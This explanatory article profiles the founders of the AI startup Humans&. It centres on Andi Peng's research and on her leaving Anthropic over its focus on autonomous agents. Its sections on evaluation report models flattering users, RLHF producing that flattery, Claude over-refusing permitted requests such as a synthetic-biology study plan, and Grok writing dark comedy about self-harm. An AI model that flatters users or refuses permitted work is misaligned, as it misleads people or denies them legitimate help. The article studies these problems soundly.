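# The founders of Humans&amp; and why they left their AI labs

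## Humans&amp; and its five founders

Humans&amp; is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Andi Peng, Eric Zelikman, Yuchen He, Georges Harik and Noah Goodman founded it in autumn 2025. It became widely known on 20 January 2026, when it announced $480 million in funding at a valuation of $4.48 billion. At the time it had about 20 staff and had released nothing. It calls itself a "human-centric" frontier AI lab. Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, train general-purpose AI models that are at or near the best available. The company uses "human-centric" to describe AI that helps people work with one another.

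The founders' earlier jobs drew attention because some of them had worked at those same labs. The usual account is that they quit because the large labs build AI to replace people. The investment firm Forerunner's portfolio page, *humans&amp;*, links to the New York Times article that did most to spread this account, under the title "An A.I. Start-Up Says It Wants to Empower Workers, Not Replace Them". The contrast is between automation, where AI does a task in place of a person, and augmentation, where AI helps a person do it. The company planned to do some of both from the start. SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans&amp; raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026), citing the Times, reports that the company's models would speed up collaboration and online research but also automate "other tasks that suit machines".

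Andi Peng came from Anthropic and had worked there on the later stages of training its Claude models. Peng left Humans&amp; in July 2026, less than a year after the company began. Eric Zelikman, the chief executive, was an early employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and before that a doctoral candidate at Stanford University. At Stanford, Zelikman wrote STaR, a paper on training a language model with reasoning steps it has written itself. Yuchen He also worked at xAI and, like Zelikman, helped develop its chatbot, Grok. They are the only two founders who came from the same frontier AI lab.

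Georges Harik was Google's seventh employee and helped build its first advertising systems. Harik also invested in Humans&amp; and led its first funding round with the venture capital firm SV Angel. Noah Goodman is a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford and has worked at Google DeepMind. Press reports in January 2026 still described Goodman as a Stanford professor, so Goodman may not have left the university.

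| Founder | Earlier employers | Date of leaving | Status at Humans&amp; |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andi Peng | Anthropic | Before January 2026 | Co-founder; left in July 2026 |
| Eric Zelikman | xAI | September 2025 | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Yuchen He | xAI | Before January 2026 | Co-founder |
| Georges Harik | Google | Years before Humans&amp; | Co-founder and lead investor |
| Noah Goodman | Stanford, Google DeepMind | Still a Stanford professor in January 2026 | Co-founder |

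### What the founders had worked on

Most of these people made their names training language models, and descriptions of their work assume that the reader knows the stages of training. The descriptions also conflict. *Humans&amp; Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation* (Chowdhry, 2026) relays the company's announcement, which describes Zelikman as a key contributor to the pretraining data for Grok 2. *Announcing our investment in humans&amp;*, by Ramakrishnan (2026), one of the company's investors, says that Zelikman led post-training for the same model, which is a different stage of training.

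In pretraining, the first stage, engineers assemble a very large collection of text, and the model learns to predict it piece by piece. Given the start of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the one that actually follows. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. A person who works on pretraining data decides what goes into the collection.

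A pretrained model can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training, which covers the later stages of training, teaches it to do so and shapes other behavior, such as how it follows instructions or admits uncertainty. GV's *How AI Gets Smart*, a write-up of a talk by a Google DeepMind speaker, compares pretraining to an undergraduate degree and post-training to a first job. It also credits pretraining with most of the biggest leaps in capability.

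Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, or RL. The model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Suppose it attempts a mathematics problem ten times and gets it right three times. The training program raises the probability of the steps in those three attempts and lowers the probability of those in the other seven. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the program rewards that reasoning, called a rationale or chain of thought, along with the answer. As SiliconANGLE points out, RL spares researchers the cost of adding explanatory labels to their data, but it can need a great many graphics cards.

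The founders' stated ambitions depend on two harder versions of reinforcement learning (RL). In long-horizon RL, the score depends on the result of many steps. Nine good decisions and one bad one may earn a poor score, and the training method has to identify which step was at fault. In multi-agent RL, several AI systems or people act in the same setting and affect one another, so a move that worked before can fail once the others have changed their behaviour.

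Ramakrishnan lists both among the strengths of the founding team, meaning the wider group of about 20 early staff, and contrasts Humans&amp; with big labs that optimise for benchmarks and single-turn tasks. That contrast was already too simple when Humans&amp; made its announcement, because Google had just published a model design for long-horizon tasks, and SiliconANGLE called such tasks a major focus of the field.

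The company's account of Zelikman's part in Grok 2 is probably the safer one, since Zelikman runs the company, though both accounts could be true. In both, Zelikman worked on reinforcement learning for Grok 4's agents, the systems that carry out tasks over several steps.

### From September 2025 to the seed round

Zelikman left xAI in September 2025. In October, the press reported that he was seeking $1 billion for a new company at a valuation of $4 billion to $5 billion. Scale Venture Partners' portfolio page, *Humans&amp;*, dates the firm's first investment in the company to the same month. Ramakrishnan, who works at Scale, recalls that the firm invested before the founders had found an office.

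The January announcement concerned the seed round, a young company's first large sale of shares to investors. SV Angel and Harik led it. Other investors included Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI; Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos; Emerson Collective, a philanthropic and investment company; and GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent Alphabet. GV's investment slightly complicates the story of a break with the large labs, because Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind.

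The valuation is the price the sale implies for the whole company. If the $4.48 billion includes the new money, as quoted valuations commonly do, investors bought a little under 11 percent. Raising $1 billion on the terms reported in October would have meant selling between 20 and 25 percent. So the founders raised about half the money they had reportedly wanted and sold about half as much of the company, at a valuation within the range first reported.

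The amount raised is slightly uncertain. Reuters' *AI startup Humans&amp; raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation* (2026) attributes the $480 million figure to the company, and nearly everyone else repeats it. But Goodwin (2026), the law firm that handled the financing, later put the round at "over $500 million", at about the same valuation. More investors may have joined after the announcement, though Goodwin doesn't explain the difference. The $4.8 billion valuation in the headline of Bowden's *New AI Startup Humans&amp; Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* (2026) looks like a mistake, since the article itself gives $4.48 billion.

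Sources also disagree about the company's age. Particle.news' *Humans&amp; Lands $480 Million Seed at $4.48 Billion Valuation*, an automated news digest, dates the founding to September 2025. SiliconANGLE called the company three months old on 20 January, which points to late October. The first date matches Zelikman's exit and the second falls in the month of Scale's first investment, so they may mark different beginnings. Nobody has published a date of incorporation that would settle the question. Whichever date is right, the October funding reports came weeks after Zelikman's departure.

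### Who counts as a founder

The company names five founders, but other sources differ, and only Zelikman appears on every list. Scale Venture Partners lists the same five under "Team" on its portfolio page, but its 21 January announcement names only Zelikman and Harik as founders. Forerunner lists Zelikman, Goodman and Peng, but not Harik, who co-led the funding round. The news site Founded lists Zelikman, Harik, Peng and Yuchen He as founders and Goodman as an adviser.

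Timing may explain part of this. Scale invested at the very start, and its announcement may reflect a stage when two people had an idea and the rest had not yet joined. Forerunner dates its investment to 2026, when the roster was public, so its omission of Harik is harder to explain and may only be a careless error on a web page. Because a company decides who gets the title "founder", its own list is the sensible one to use, though it does not show who was there first.

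The choice of list affects how many founders count as having recently left a frontier AI lab. In Scale's two-name version, only one had, because Harik worked at Google years earlier. The list of five adds Peng and Yuchen He to that count, and Goodman with some qualification.

Accounts of where the founders came from also vary. Reuters describes them as former OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI researchers, while Bowden lists Anthropic, xAI and Google. Reuters omits Anthropic, the only lab that a founder publicly criticised when explaining a departure. It may have included OpenAI because members of the founding team had worked there, and several reports don't clearly distinguish that team from the five founders.

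### What the January reporting rests on

In January 2026, TechCrunch, Crunchbase News and the New York Times, in an article by Cade Metz, published interviews with people at Humans&. Almost everything on record from that month about the founders' motives comes from these interviews, including Peng's objection to Anthropic's emphasis on AI that works by itself.

Most of the other coverage rewrites existing material, some of it openly. Chowdhry worked from an announcement the company sent in. SiliconANGLE combined the announcement with a company blog post and the Times, and Bowden credits the Times even for the size of the round. Particle.news repeats Peng's remark to Crunchbase News that most of the capital would go to compute, the processing power needed to train models. A quotation from one interview is still a single source, even when ten outlets repeat it. Scale, Forerunner and Felicis,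 which invested in Humans&amp;, published their own posts, and Felicis's says that AI needs "a new approach" to reach its full potential. The investors' posts are good evidence of how the company wanted to be seen, but poor evidence about the labs its founders had left.

Some pages add material of their own. Fintool's *Humans&amp; Raises $480M at $4.48B Valuation in Second-Largest AI Seed Round Ever* (2026), bylined "Fintool Agent", says without attribution that the deal was all cash and gave investors no liquidation preference, which is a right to get their money back ahead of other shareholders. Its headline ranks the round second among AI seed rounds, while its first paragraph ranks it second in the history of venture capital. The company had claimed only "one of the largest seed rounds in the AI industry". Other retellings include scenes from the founders' lives with no visible source.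 These scenes may be invented and can't be used as evidence of why anyone resigned.

### The money on offer

In late 2025, a researcher who disliked the direction of a large lab could raise money for an alternative on a scale that earlier critics could not. *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare*, by the Fortune editor Garfinkle (2026), reports a calculation by the data company Crunchbase that more than 40 percent of the money invested in seed and Series A rounds in the first weeks of 2026 went into rounds of $100 million or more. (Series A is the round that normally follows the seed.) The headline gives the figure as 40 percent of the rounds themselves, which is a different and much stronger claim. The period is also so short that Humans&amp; alone could have moved the figure.

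Garfinkle groups Humans&amp; with other startups that raised large rounds: Ricursive Intelligence, with a $300 million Series A, and Merge Labs, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's brain-computer interface company, with a $252 million seed round. Flapping Airplanes, a lab that works on training models with less data, raised $180 million in the same weeks, also with backing from GV. Altman had not left a lab to start Merge Labs, so not all of these companies came from departing researchers. The Information's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher’s Startup Targets Up to $1 Billion in Funding* describes a closer parallel, another new company that wanted to develop a new type of AI. Reuters also took the Humans&amp; round as a sign that investors were eager to fund labs founded by veteran researchers.

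Most money raised this way does not enrich the founders directly. Peng expected compute to take the largest share. GV puts the cost of training a state-of-the-art model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so $480 million might cover one or two. If the company rents or buys Nvidia's chips, part of Nvidia's investment goes back to Nvidia, and Garfinkle worries about this circularity across the whole industry. But at the price investors paid, the shares kept by the founders, staff and earlier backers were worth about $4 billion on paper, on the reading of the valuation used above. The company had some 20 people and nothing yet to sell. How the founders divided their part is not public.

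This motive is compatible with any reason the founders gave. It would help explain the timing, since a person may object to an employer's plans for years and resign only when they can afford an alternative. It explains their choice of direction less well. Investors in those weeks were also funding data efficiency and brain-computer interfaces, so a founder who cared only about money had no obvious need to promise AI that keeps people in the work. Staying could also have paid well, since xAI and Anthropic could offer valuable shares of their own. Nobody has published what Zelikman, Peng or Yuchen He gave up by leaving.

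## Andi Peng's research at MIT and Anthropic

Before joining Anthropic, Andi Peng spent about five years studying what goes wrong when a machine's model of a task differs from a person's. The machine may react to a detail that the person considers unimportant, or the person may trust the machine's advice for bad reasons. According to her website, Peng began her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in September 2020 and joined Anthropic in May 2024. In between, she held several internships, including one at the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, and won a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI safety. Her entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists thirteen conference papers and two journal articles up to February 2026, about half of them on robots.

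### How people use a machine's advice

One of the earliest studies Peng ran was at Microsoft Research, a year before the doctorate began. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) studied how a computer's recommendations affect the accuracy and gender bias of the person who receives them. They collected 397,907 short professional biographies from the web, removed the names and the opening sentence that gave each person's job, and trained two models to guess the job from the rest. One was a bag-of-words model, which uses the words that occur but ignores their order. The other was a neural network, whose workings are harder to follow. As a baseline, they added a third model that chose at random.

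The researchers recruited participants online in 2019 and showed them eight biographies at a time. In one task, four biographies belonged to surgeons and four to physicians, two jobs the models often confused, and participants had to pick the four surgeons. The study used two similar pairs, attorneys with paralegals and professors with teachers, and balanced the numbers of women and men. Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations from one of the three models, in the same layout and with no indication of which model had made them. Altogether, participants made 38,400 judgments on 9,600 biographies.

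People working alone found between 52 and 61 percent of the right candidates, where guessing would give 50. With the neural network's advice they found 61 to 70 percent, and with the bag-of-words model's advice 66 to 75 percent. But in all six occupations, both models were more accurate alone than when they advised a person. The network alone found 79 to 89 percent. This is some evidence against the idea that people and machines complement one another, although the task had a known right answer, which real hiring usually lacks.

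The results on bias are less clear. Peng and colleagues measured bias as the share of qualified women who were picked minus the share of qualified men who were picked. For paralegals, people working alone favored women by 9 percentage points. The network favored women by 11 points, but people with its advice favored them by only 3, which was no longer statistically significant. The bag-of-words model favored women by 23 points, and people with its advice favored them by 15. The researchers concluded that the network reduced human bias while the bag-of-words model added to it. Their surgeon results are a reason for caution. People alone favored men by 6 points and people with the bag-of-words model's advice by 16, but people with random advice also favored men, by 13. Random advice favors neither sex, so some of the increase probably had another cause.

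Participants also followed wrong advice more often when it came from the bag-of-words model (70 to 81 percent of the time) than when it came from the network (50 to 66 percent). Peng and colleagues suggest that people trust picks based on telling words more because they can make sense of them, but they did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, people may be less likely to catch a model's mistakes when the model is easier to understand.

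### Teaching a robot what to ignore

At MIT, Peng worked mainly on the opposite problem, a machine that misreads what a person wants. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, begin with a household robot that can fetch mugs. In the factory it practiced on ceramic and metal ones. At home its owner asks for a glass mug, and the robot crashes. The owner can see that it failed but can't tell whether the glass, the coffee table or the position of the mug was to blame. The method has five steps:

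1. The owner shows the robot once how to fetch the glass mug.
2. A program edits the image of the scene and runs the robot's existing policy, the rule that turns camera images into movements, on each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit after which the robot's movements match the owner's. Here the edit is from glass to ceramic.
3. The owner compares the failed attempt with the imagined successful one, which the researchers call a counterfactual demonstration, and says whether the mug's material should matter.
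4. If the owner says no, the program copies the owner's demonstration, changes the material in each copy and leaves the movements alone.
5. The robot trains on the copies and learns to treat mugs of different materials alike.

In the second step, the smallest edit is the one that changes the fewest features. The movements match if the robot's action differs from the owner's by less than a fixed limit at every moment. The third step is needed because only the owner knows whether the material matters. An owner who wanted a mug and considers the glass object a cup will say that it does, and the program then makes no copies.

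The fourth step saves the owner from repeating demonstrations. The Robot Report quotes Peng as saying, "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs." One of the test environments, a simulated tabletop with a robot arm, has 81 colors and textures, so one demonstration there can become 81 if color doesn't matter.

Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulations with 20 people, who gave 240 responses. In a pilot, none of five participants could pick out the right features better than chance without help. Counterfactuals made participants significantly more accurate in all three simulations, with the largest gain in the tabletop one. Participants seem to have answered each question first without the counterfactual and then with it, so part of the gain may come from a second look at the question.

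In tasks where the edited feature did matter to the goal, participants said so 79 percent of the time. The other 21 percent of answers would have taught the robot to ignore something important, which is a high error rate for a robot in someone's kitchen. The conditions were also easier than in a real home, because the experimenters told participants what their goal was, a program supplied the demonstrations, and the software had a list of the features it could edit. The researchers acknowledge that such a list may be hard to get for a cluttered room.

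The following year, Peng used a language model to do most of the person's work. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues had a person describe the task in a few words, such as picking up something that holds water. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, then marked which of the possible objects and colors were relevant, in this case a pan, a bowl and a container. The software blanked out everything else in the image before the robot trained on it.

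The researchers also asked 18 people to choose the relevant features by hand. This took much longer than correcting GPT-4's list, and the robots did about equally well with either method or with no human correction at all. Peng and colleagues still see a use for human correction where the stakes are high or personal tastes differ. Spot, a four-legged robot, learned two household jobs, bringing fruit and throwing away a drink, from one demonstration each. Most of the failures came from software that described objects poorly.

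This paper's method automates a tedious job that people had done, and the paper reports the time saved as a success, though a person still decides what the robot is for. The MIT papers are therefore not a sustained argument against automation.

### Asking people for their reasons

A paper that came out in the month Peng joined Anthropic is the closest to how labs train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and pick the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

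exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is the reward model's score. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that people made.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use mushrooms to explain why a choice alone doesn't reveal the reason for it. If a forager prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy red one, a reward model can't infer from that choice whether color or weight mattered. The researchers therefore also asked people which mushroom was better on each feature and which features had mattered to their choice. If a person mentions only color and shape, the method treats weight as irrelevant and adds a comparison in which the mushrooms' weights are swapped and the person's choice stays the same. If three of a mushroom's six features are irrelevant, one answer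 can yield up to seven extra comparisons.

In simulations, reward models trained this way became accurate after fewer examples than models trained on plain comparisons. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. Peng and colleagues then ran the experiment with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and got similar results.

They also report no statistically significant increase in time for people who answered the full set of questions, compared with people who made plain comparisons. This is weak evidence, because with 12 people in a group, only a large difference would show up. People who compared the features but did not describe their reasons did take longer, although they had, if anything, less to do. All the participants were applying a scoring rule that the researchers had given them, so the study did not test how well people can explain their own tastes.

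### Peng's jobs at Anthropic

When joining Anthropic, Peng wrote that the job was to "help make models safer". Later accounts describe the work differently. TechCrunch's *Humans&amp;, a 'human-centric' AI startup founded by Anthropic, xAI, Google alums* says that Peng worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for Claude 3.5 through 4.5. Telecom Live's *An AI startup says it wants to empower workers, not replace them*, which reprints the opening of the New York Times article, describes a team that tried to stop Anthropic's technology from telling lies or damaging users' mental health. MATS's *Andi Peng*, an undated biography from a training program for AI safety researchers, says that Peng "leads national security safety evaluations at Anthropic". Such evaluations test, for example, whether a model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

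All three accounts may be accurate. Peng was at Anthropic for at most 20 months, but she could have changed teams in that time, and the same person can test a model for dangerous behavior and help train that behavior out. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month after she arrived and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so TechCrunch's range of models covers nearly her whole time there and gives little idea of what she did on any of them. Only the MATS biography gives her a leading role, and none of the three accounts connects her with a particular test or result.

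### How labs measure flattery, dishonesty and harm

A lab that wants its model to stop flattering people first has to count how often it does so. Researchers can ask factual questions in two versions, one plain and one in which the user mentions a mistaken belief about the answer. If a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right in the plain version and 70 in the other, mentioning the mistaken beliefs has reduced its score by 20 correct answers. In another common test, the user objects to a correct answer, and researchers count how often the model gives in. They can also present the same poem once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and see whether the praise changes.

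Dishonesty is harder to count, because a false statement may be an ordinary mistake. Researchers often use questions with known answers and count "I don't know" responses separately. A model that gives 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 "I don't know" responses is slightly less accurate than one that gives 65 right and 35 wrong, but it misleads people far less often. To identify a lie in the strict sense, researchers need some sign that the model had the right information, such as reasoning that reaches a different conclusion from its final answer.

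To test for harm to distressed users, researchers write conversations in which a user hints at self-harm or asks the model to agree with a delusion. People or other AI models then grade the replies against written criteria, such as whether a reply treats the hint as serious, suggests help and avoids encouraging the plan. A conversation may need many turns, because a model can respond well at first and gradually start going along with the user. Researchers also need to count overcautious replies, such as giving a nursing student who asks about suicide rates only a crisis line number instead of the rates.

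Post-training can change all of this. Engineers can train the model on examples of good replies, or give a lower reward to replies that flatter. But RLHF can also cause flattery. Some raters prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Peng knew the method's weaknesses before working at Anthropic, and dblp lists Peng as one of 32 co-authors on a 2023 survey of RLHF's open problems.

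The mushroom method could in principle help with this. If raters say they chose an answer for its accuracy, training need not teach the reward model to favor the praise it contains. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic ever used the method. Peng and colleagues warned that the swapping step may be difficult with text, because it is hard to swap the toxicity of two paragraphs without changing anything else.

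### When a model's rules conflict

Anthropic also trains Claude on written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. Other labs use similar documents, often called model specifications, and the training can only be as consistent as the document. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem and is the one Anthropic safety paper that clearly bears Andi Peng's name. Peng is the third of five authors and lists Anthropic as her employer. The first author, Jifan Zhang, belonged to the company's fellowship program. The paper doesn't specify what each author contributed.

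They looked for requests that force a model to choose between two good principles. In one of their examples, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50 percent on IT costs, with no caveats. The model can't both please the user and tell the truth, because following the instruction would mean presenting a guess as a certainty.

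Zhang and colleagues started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They collected replies from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A Claude model wrote a scale for each value, from 0 for a reply that strongly opposes it to 6 for one that strongly favors it, and the researchers used these scales to score the replies. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 5 and six score 2. More than 70,000 of some 300,000 requests produced high disagreement.

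Next they checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one that was public at the time. All five fell short on 1.1 percent of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1 percent of the requests over which OpenAI's models disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues infer that the rules are often at fault, because when five different replies each break a rule, there may be no reply that follows them all. The inference is reasonable, but the count includes replies that were merely ambiguous. Pairs of the three AI models that judged the replies also agreed only 68 to 77 percent of the time.

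Claude's results were mixed. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Zhang and colleagues write that Claude models refused questionable requests up to seven times as often as other models, usually with an explanation and an offer of other help. Some refusals were mistakes, such as when Claude 4 Opus refused to write a study plan in synthetic biology. Grok 4, which Peng's future co-founder Eric Zelikman had helped to train, erred the other way and was more willing to write dark comedy about self-harm and suicide. These findings relate to honesty and users' mental health, but they don't directly measure lies, flattery or harm to users, so they can't confirm the Times's description of Peng's team.

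Several other Anthropic papers, on prompts that get around a model's safety training, name Alwin Peng, a different researcher, as an author. dblp lists no papers by Andi Peng on that subject.

Research on written rules continued after Peng left. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a 2026 audit, splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's specification into 197, and tests models on them in long conversations with a hostile user. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents about their specification before the usual training in good behavior. Two models that then received identical training could still end up with different values if their documents had discussed different specifications. The wording of the rules therefore matters more than the 2025 paper had suggested.

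### A paper on collaboration

In October 2025, the month of the specification paper, Peng was also the tenth of fourteen authors on a paper about AI agents, this time under MIT's name. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is much closer in subject to what Humans&amp; would promise in January. It objects that developers judge agents by whether they finish a task in one go, when people often don't know what they want until they have seen part of the result. In one of its cases, a client who has just bought a home and had a child asks an agent for financial advice, and later realizes that they first described their tolerance for risk wrongly. The agent has already built its plan on that description, and its corrected advice contradicts itself.

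Shen and colleagues propose measuring how much the result improves as the user puts in more effort. They record the value of the joint work after every round of conversation, take the highest value for each task, and average these over all tasks. They also measure how much the work improves after the first full draft. A good collaborator keeps adding value as the user contributes more, which gives the user a reason to keep working with it. In a simulation of travel planning, current agents did poorly by this standard, and extra effort from the user often brought little or no improvement over an agent working alone.

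The paper attributes this result to the agents, which handle each request as it comes and follow no overall plan. But the hiring experiment six years earlier had a similar result, in which adding a person to a good model made it less accurate. Such results could mean that developers should build better partners, or that some tasks don't need the person. The paper takes the first view, as did the company Peng helped found.

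## Why Andi Peng left Anthropic, and later Humans&

In January 2026, Andi Peng told the New York Times why she had left Anthropic. She said the company was training its model to work autonomously, and loved to advertise how the model could churn away at a task for 8, 24 or 50 hours. "That was never my motivation," she said. "I think of machines and humans as complementary." Landymore reprints her four-sentence explanation in *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood*, a skeptical article on the technology site Futurism.

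The Times put the four sentences in an article about replacing workers, and Landymore sets them beside forecasts of mass job loss. None of the four mentions jobs, but it is fair to read them as being about jobs because "complementary" has a settled meaning in economics. Two things are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, like printers and ink, and substitutes if more of one makes the other less needed. A model that finishes a job alone looks like a substitute for the person who used to do it.

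Peng did not accuse Anthropic of neglecting safety, which had been part of her work there. She also did not describe a quarrel or a particular decision that made her resign. She was promoting a new company when she spoke, so her explanation may be incomplete. But she probably didn't invent it for the launch, because three months earlier she had co-authored the paper by Shen and colleagues, which criticizes developers for judging AI agents by how well they finish tasks alone.

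### How long Claude could work alone

Anthropic's announcements in 2025 largely support Peng's account. In February it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. The company said that in early tests Claude Code had finished tasks in one pass that would take a person 45 minutes or more. In May it said that Claude Opus 4 could work continuously for several hours, and that in one test at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, the model had reorganized code on its own for seven hours. Anthropic also told MIT Technology Review that Opus 4 had played Pokémon for 24 hours without stopping, compared with 45 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In September it announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours.

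Two of Peng's three numbers therefore closely match public statements. The third, 50 hours, is higher than any figure in those launch announcements. She may have been thinking of internal runs or speaking loosely.

Running time is a poor measure of ability, though, because a slow model, or one that is stuck and keeps retrying, also runs for hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a different clock. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results:

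p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the model has a 25 percent chance of success on a task three times as long as its horizon.

| Model | Released | What Anthropic said | METR's time horizon |
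|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | One pass for coding tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more | About 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Works for several hours; seven in a customer's test | About 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Keeps its focus for more than 30 hours | Just under 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Handles ambiguity without hand-holding, according to testers | Nearly 5 hours |

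So the model that Anthropic advertised with a 30-hour run could be expected to succeed only half the time at work that takes a person two hours. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things, and a company naturally announces its best runs. Both rose steeply while Peng was at Anthropic, and the rise continued. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 14.5 hours on METR's measure, which the newsletter *AI 157 Burn the Boats* described as breaking METR's graph. METR warned that the estimate was very noisy because it had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

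In everyday use, people asked for much shorter stretches of work. Anthropic's February 2026 study of its agents, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1 percent of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In later research on who makes the decisions in a coding session, Anthropic again separates what benchmarks suggest Claude could do alone from how much people steer it in practice.

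Peng's claim was about training, and on that she was right. Anthropic did train for long unattended work, and it did boast about it.

### Automation and augmentation in the Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index reports also give figures on how people use Claude. A Claude model reads a large sample of conversations, with privacy safeguards, and sorts them into five patterns. Two count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and takes the result. In a feedback loop, Claude does the task and the user mostly reports what went wrong, for instance by pasting an error message. In the other three patterns, which count as augmentation, the user and Claude revise something together, the user asks for an explanation, or the user has Claude check finished work.

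In the first edition, from February 2025, augmentation accounted for 57 percent of conversations and automation for 43. By August automation was slightly ahead, at 49 percent to 47. Most of the change came from directive conversations, which had grown from 27 to 39 percent of the total in about eight months. The shift had partly reversed by November 2025, when augmentation was at 52 percent and automation at 45. Anthropic published the November figures on 15 January 2026, five days before Humans& announced its funding. Goldman (2026), in *Worried about AI taking your job?*, presented the research as evidence that the effect on jobs was not simple.

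These percentages all come from Claude's chat product. Many businesses connect Claude to their own software through a programming interface, and automation made up 77 percent of that use in August 2025. The share is higher partly because a company that sends thousands of invoices through a program doesn't plan to discuss each one with Claude. But companies are also most likely to rebuild a whole process around Claude when they use it this way, so the 77 percent figure is more relevant to Peng's argument.

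The index has two weaknesses as a test of her view. It counts conversations, so a run of many hours counts the same as a request for a synonym. It also describes how one person uses Claude, which is little evidence of what happens to anyone else's job. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, raised the second problem with Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, at a public forum in September 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), Furman asked how to classify a model that replaced his research assistant. McCrory answered that it would augment Furman and displace the assistant. The index would count a long, friendly exchange between Furman and Claude only as augmentation.

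### Anthropic's view of job loss

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Peng's remark. It would have been hard for the company to deny her premise, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning about job losses for months. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Landymore writes that Amodei "casually predicted" the loss of over half of these jobs. That is a little unfair, because Amodei said half, and he was criticizing companies and governments for playing down the danger.

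Amodei returned to the subject days after the Times article, in an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that a business adopting AI can often choose between doing the same work with fewer people and doing more work with the people it has. He thought there was some room to steer customers towards the second, but expected the market to produce both and any competitive AI company to serve both. This is the closest thing to an answer to Peng, since he accepts that the difference matters but doubts that one lab can do much about it. According to Newport in *Why Isn’t AI Taking Our Jobs?*, Amodei has since softened the forecast and now says that AI will replace large parts of existing jobs and change what employees do in them.

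By September, Anthropic was at least studying the question. McCrory told the Harvard forum that his team wanted to test whether the company could deliberately direct its technology towards complementing workers, but said he didn't know if it was possible. He also said that Claude had not yet automated all the tasks of any occupation. That is only partly reassuring, since an employer can cut staff long before then. He expected AI to widen inequality between workers because higher-paid people were adopting it first.

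Anthropic's products give mixed evidence on whether it builds AI to work with people or to do their work for them. It released Claude Cowork, an agent for office workers who don't write code, on 12 January 2026, eight days before the Humans& announcement. The name suggests a colleague, but Yahoo Finance's *Anthropic cofounder Daniela Amodei says trusted enterprise AI will transcend the hype* (2026) gives examples of delegation, in which Cowork sorts files or turns receipts into an expense report at the user's request. Cat Wu, who is responsible for product on Claude Code, told TechCrunch that such agents might reduce headcount on some teams, and that the aim was to take over tedious work such as sorting email so that people could do the parts that need judgment.

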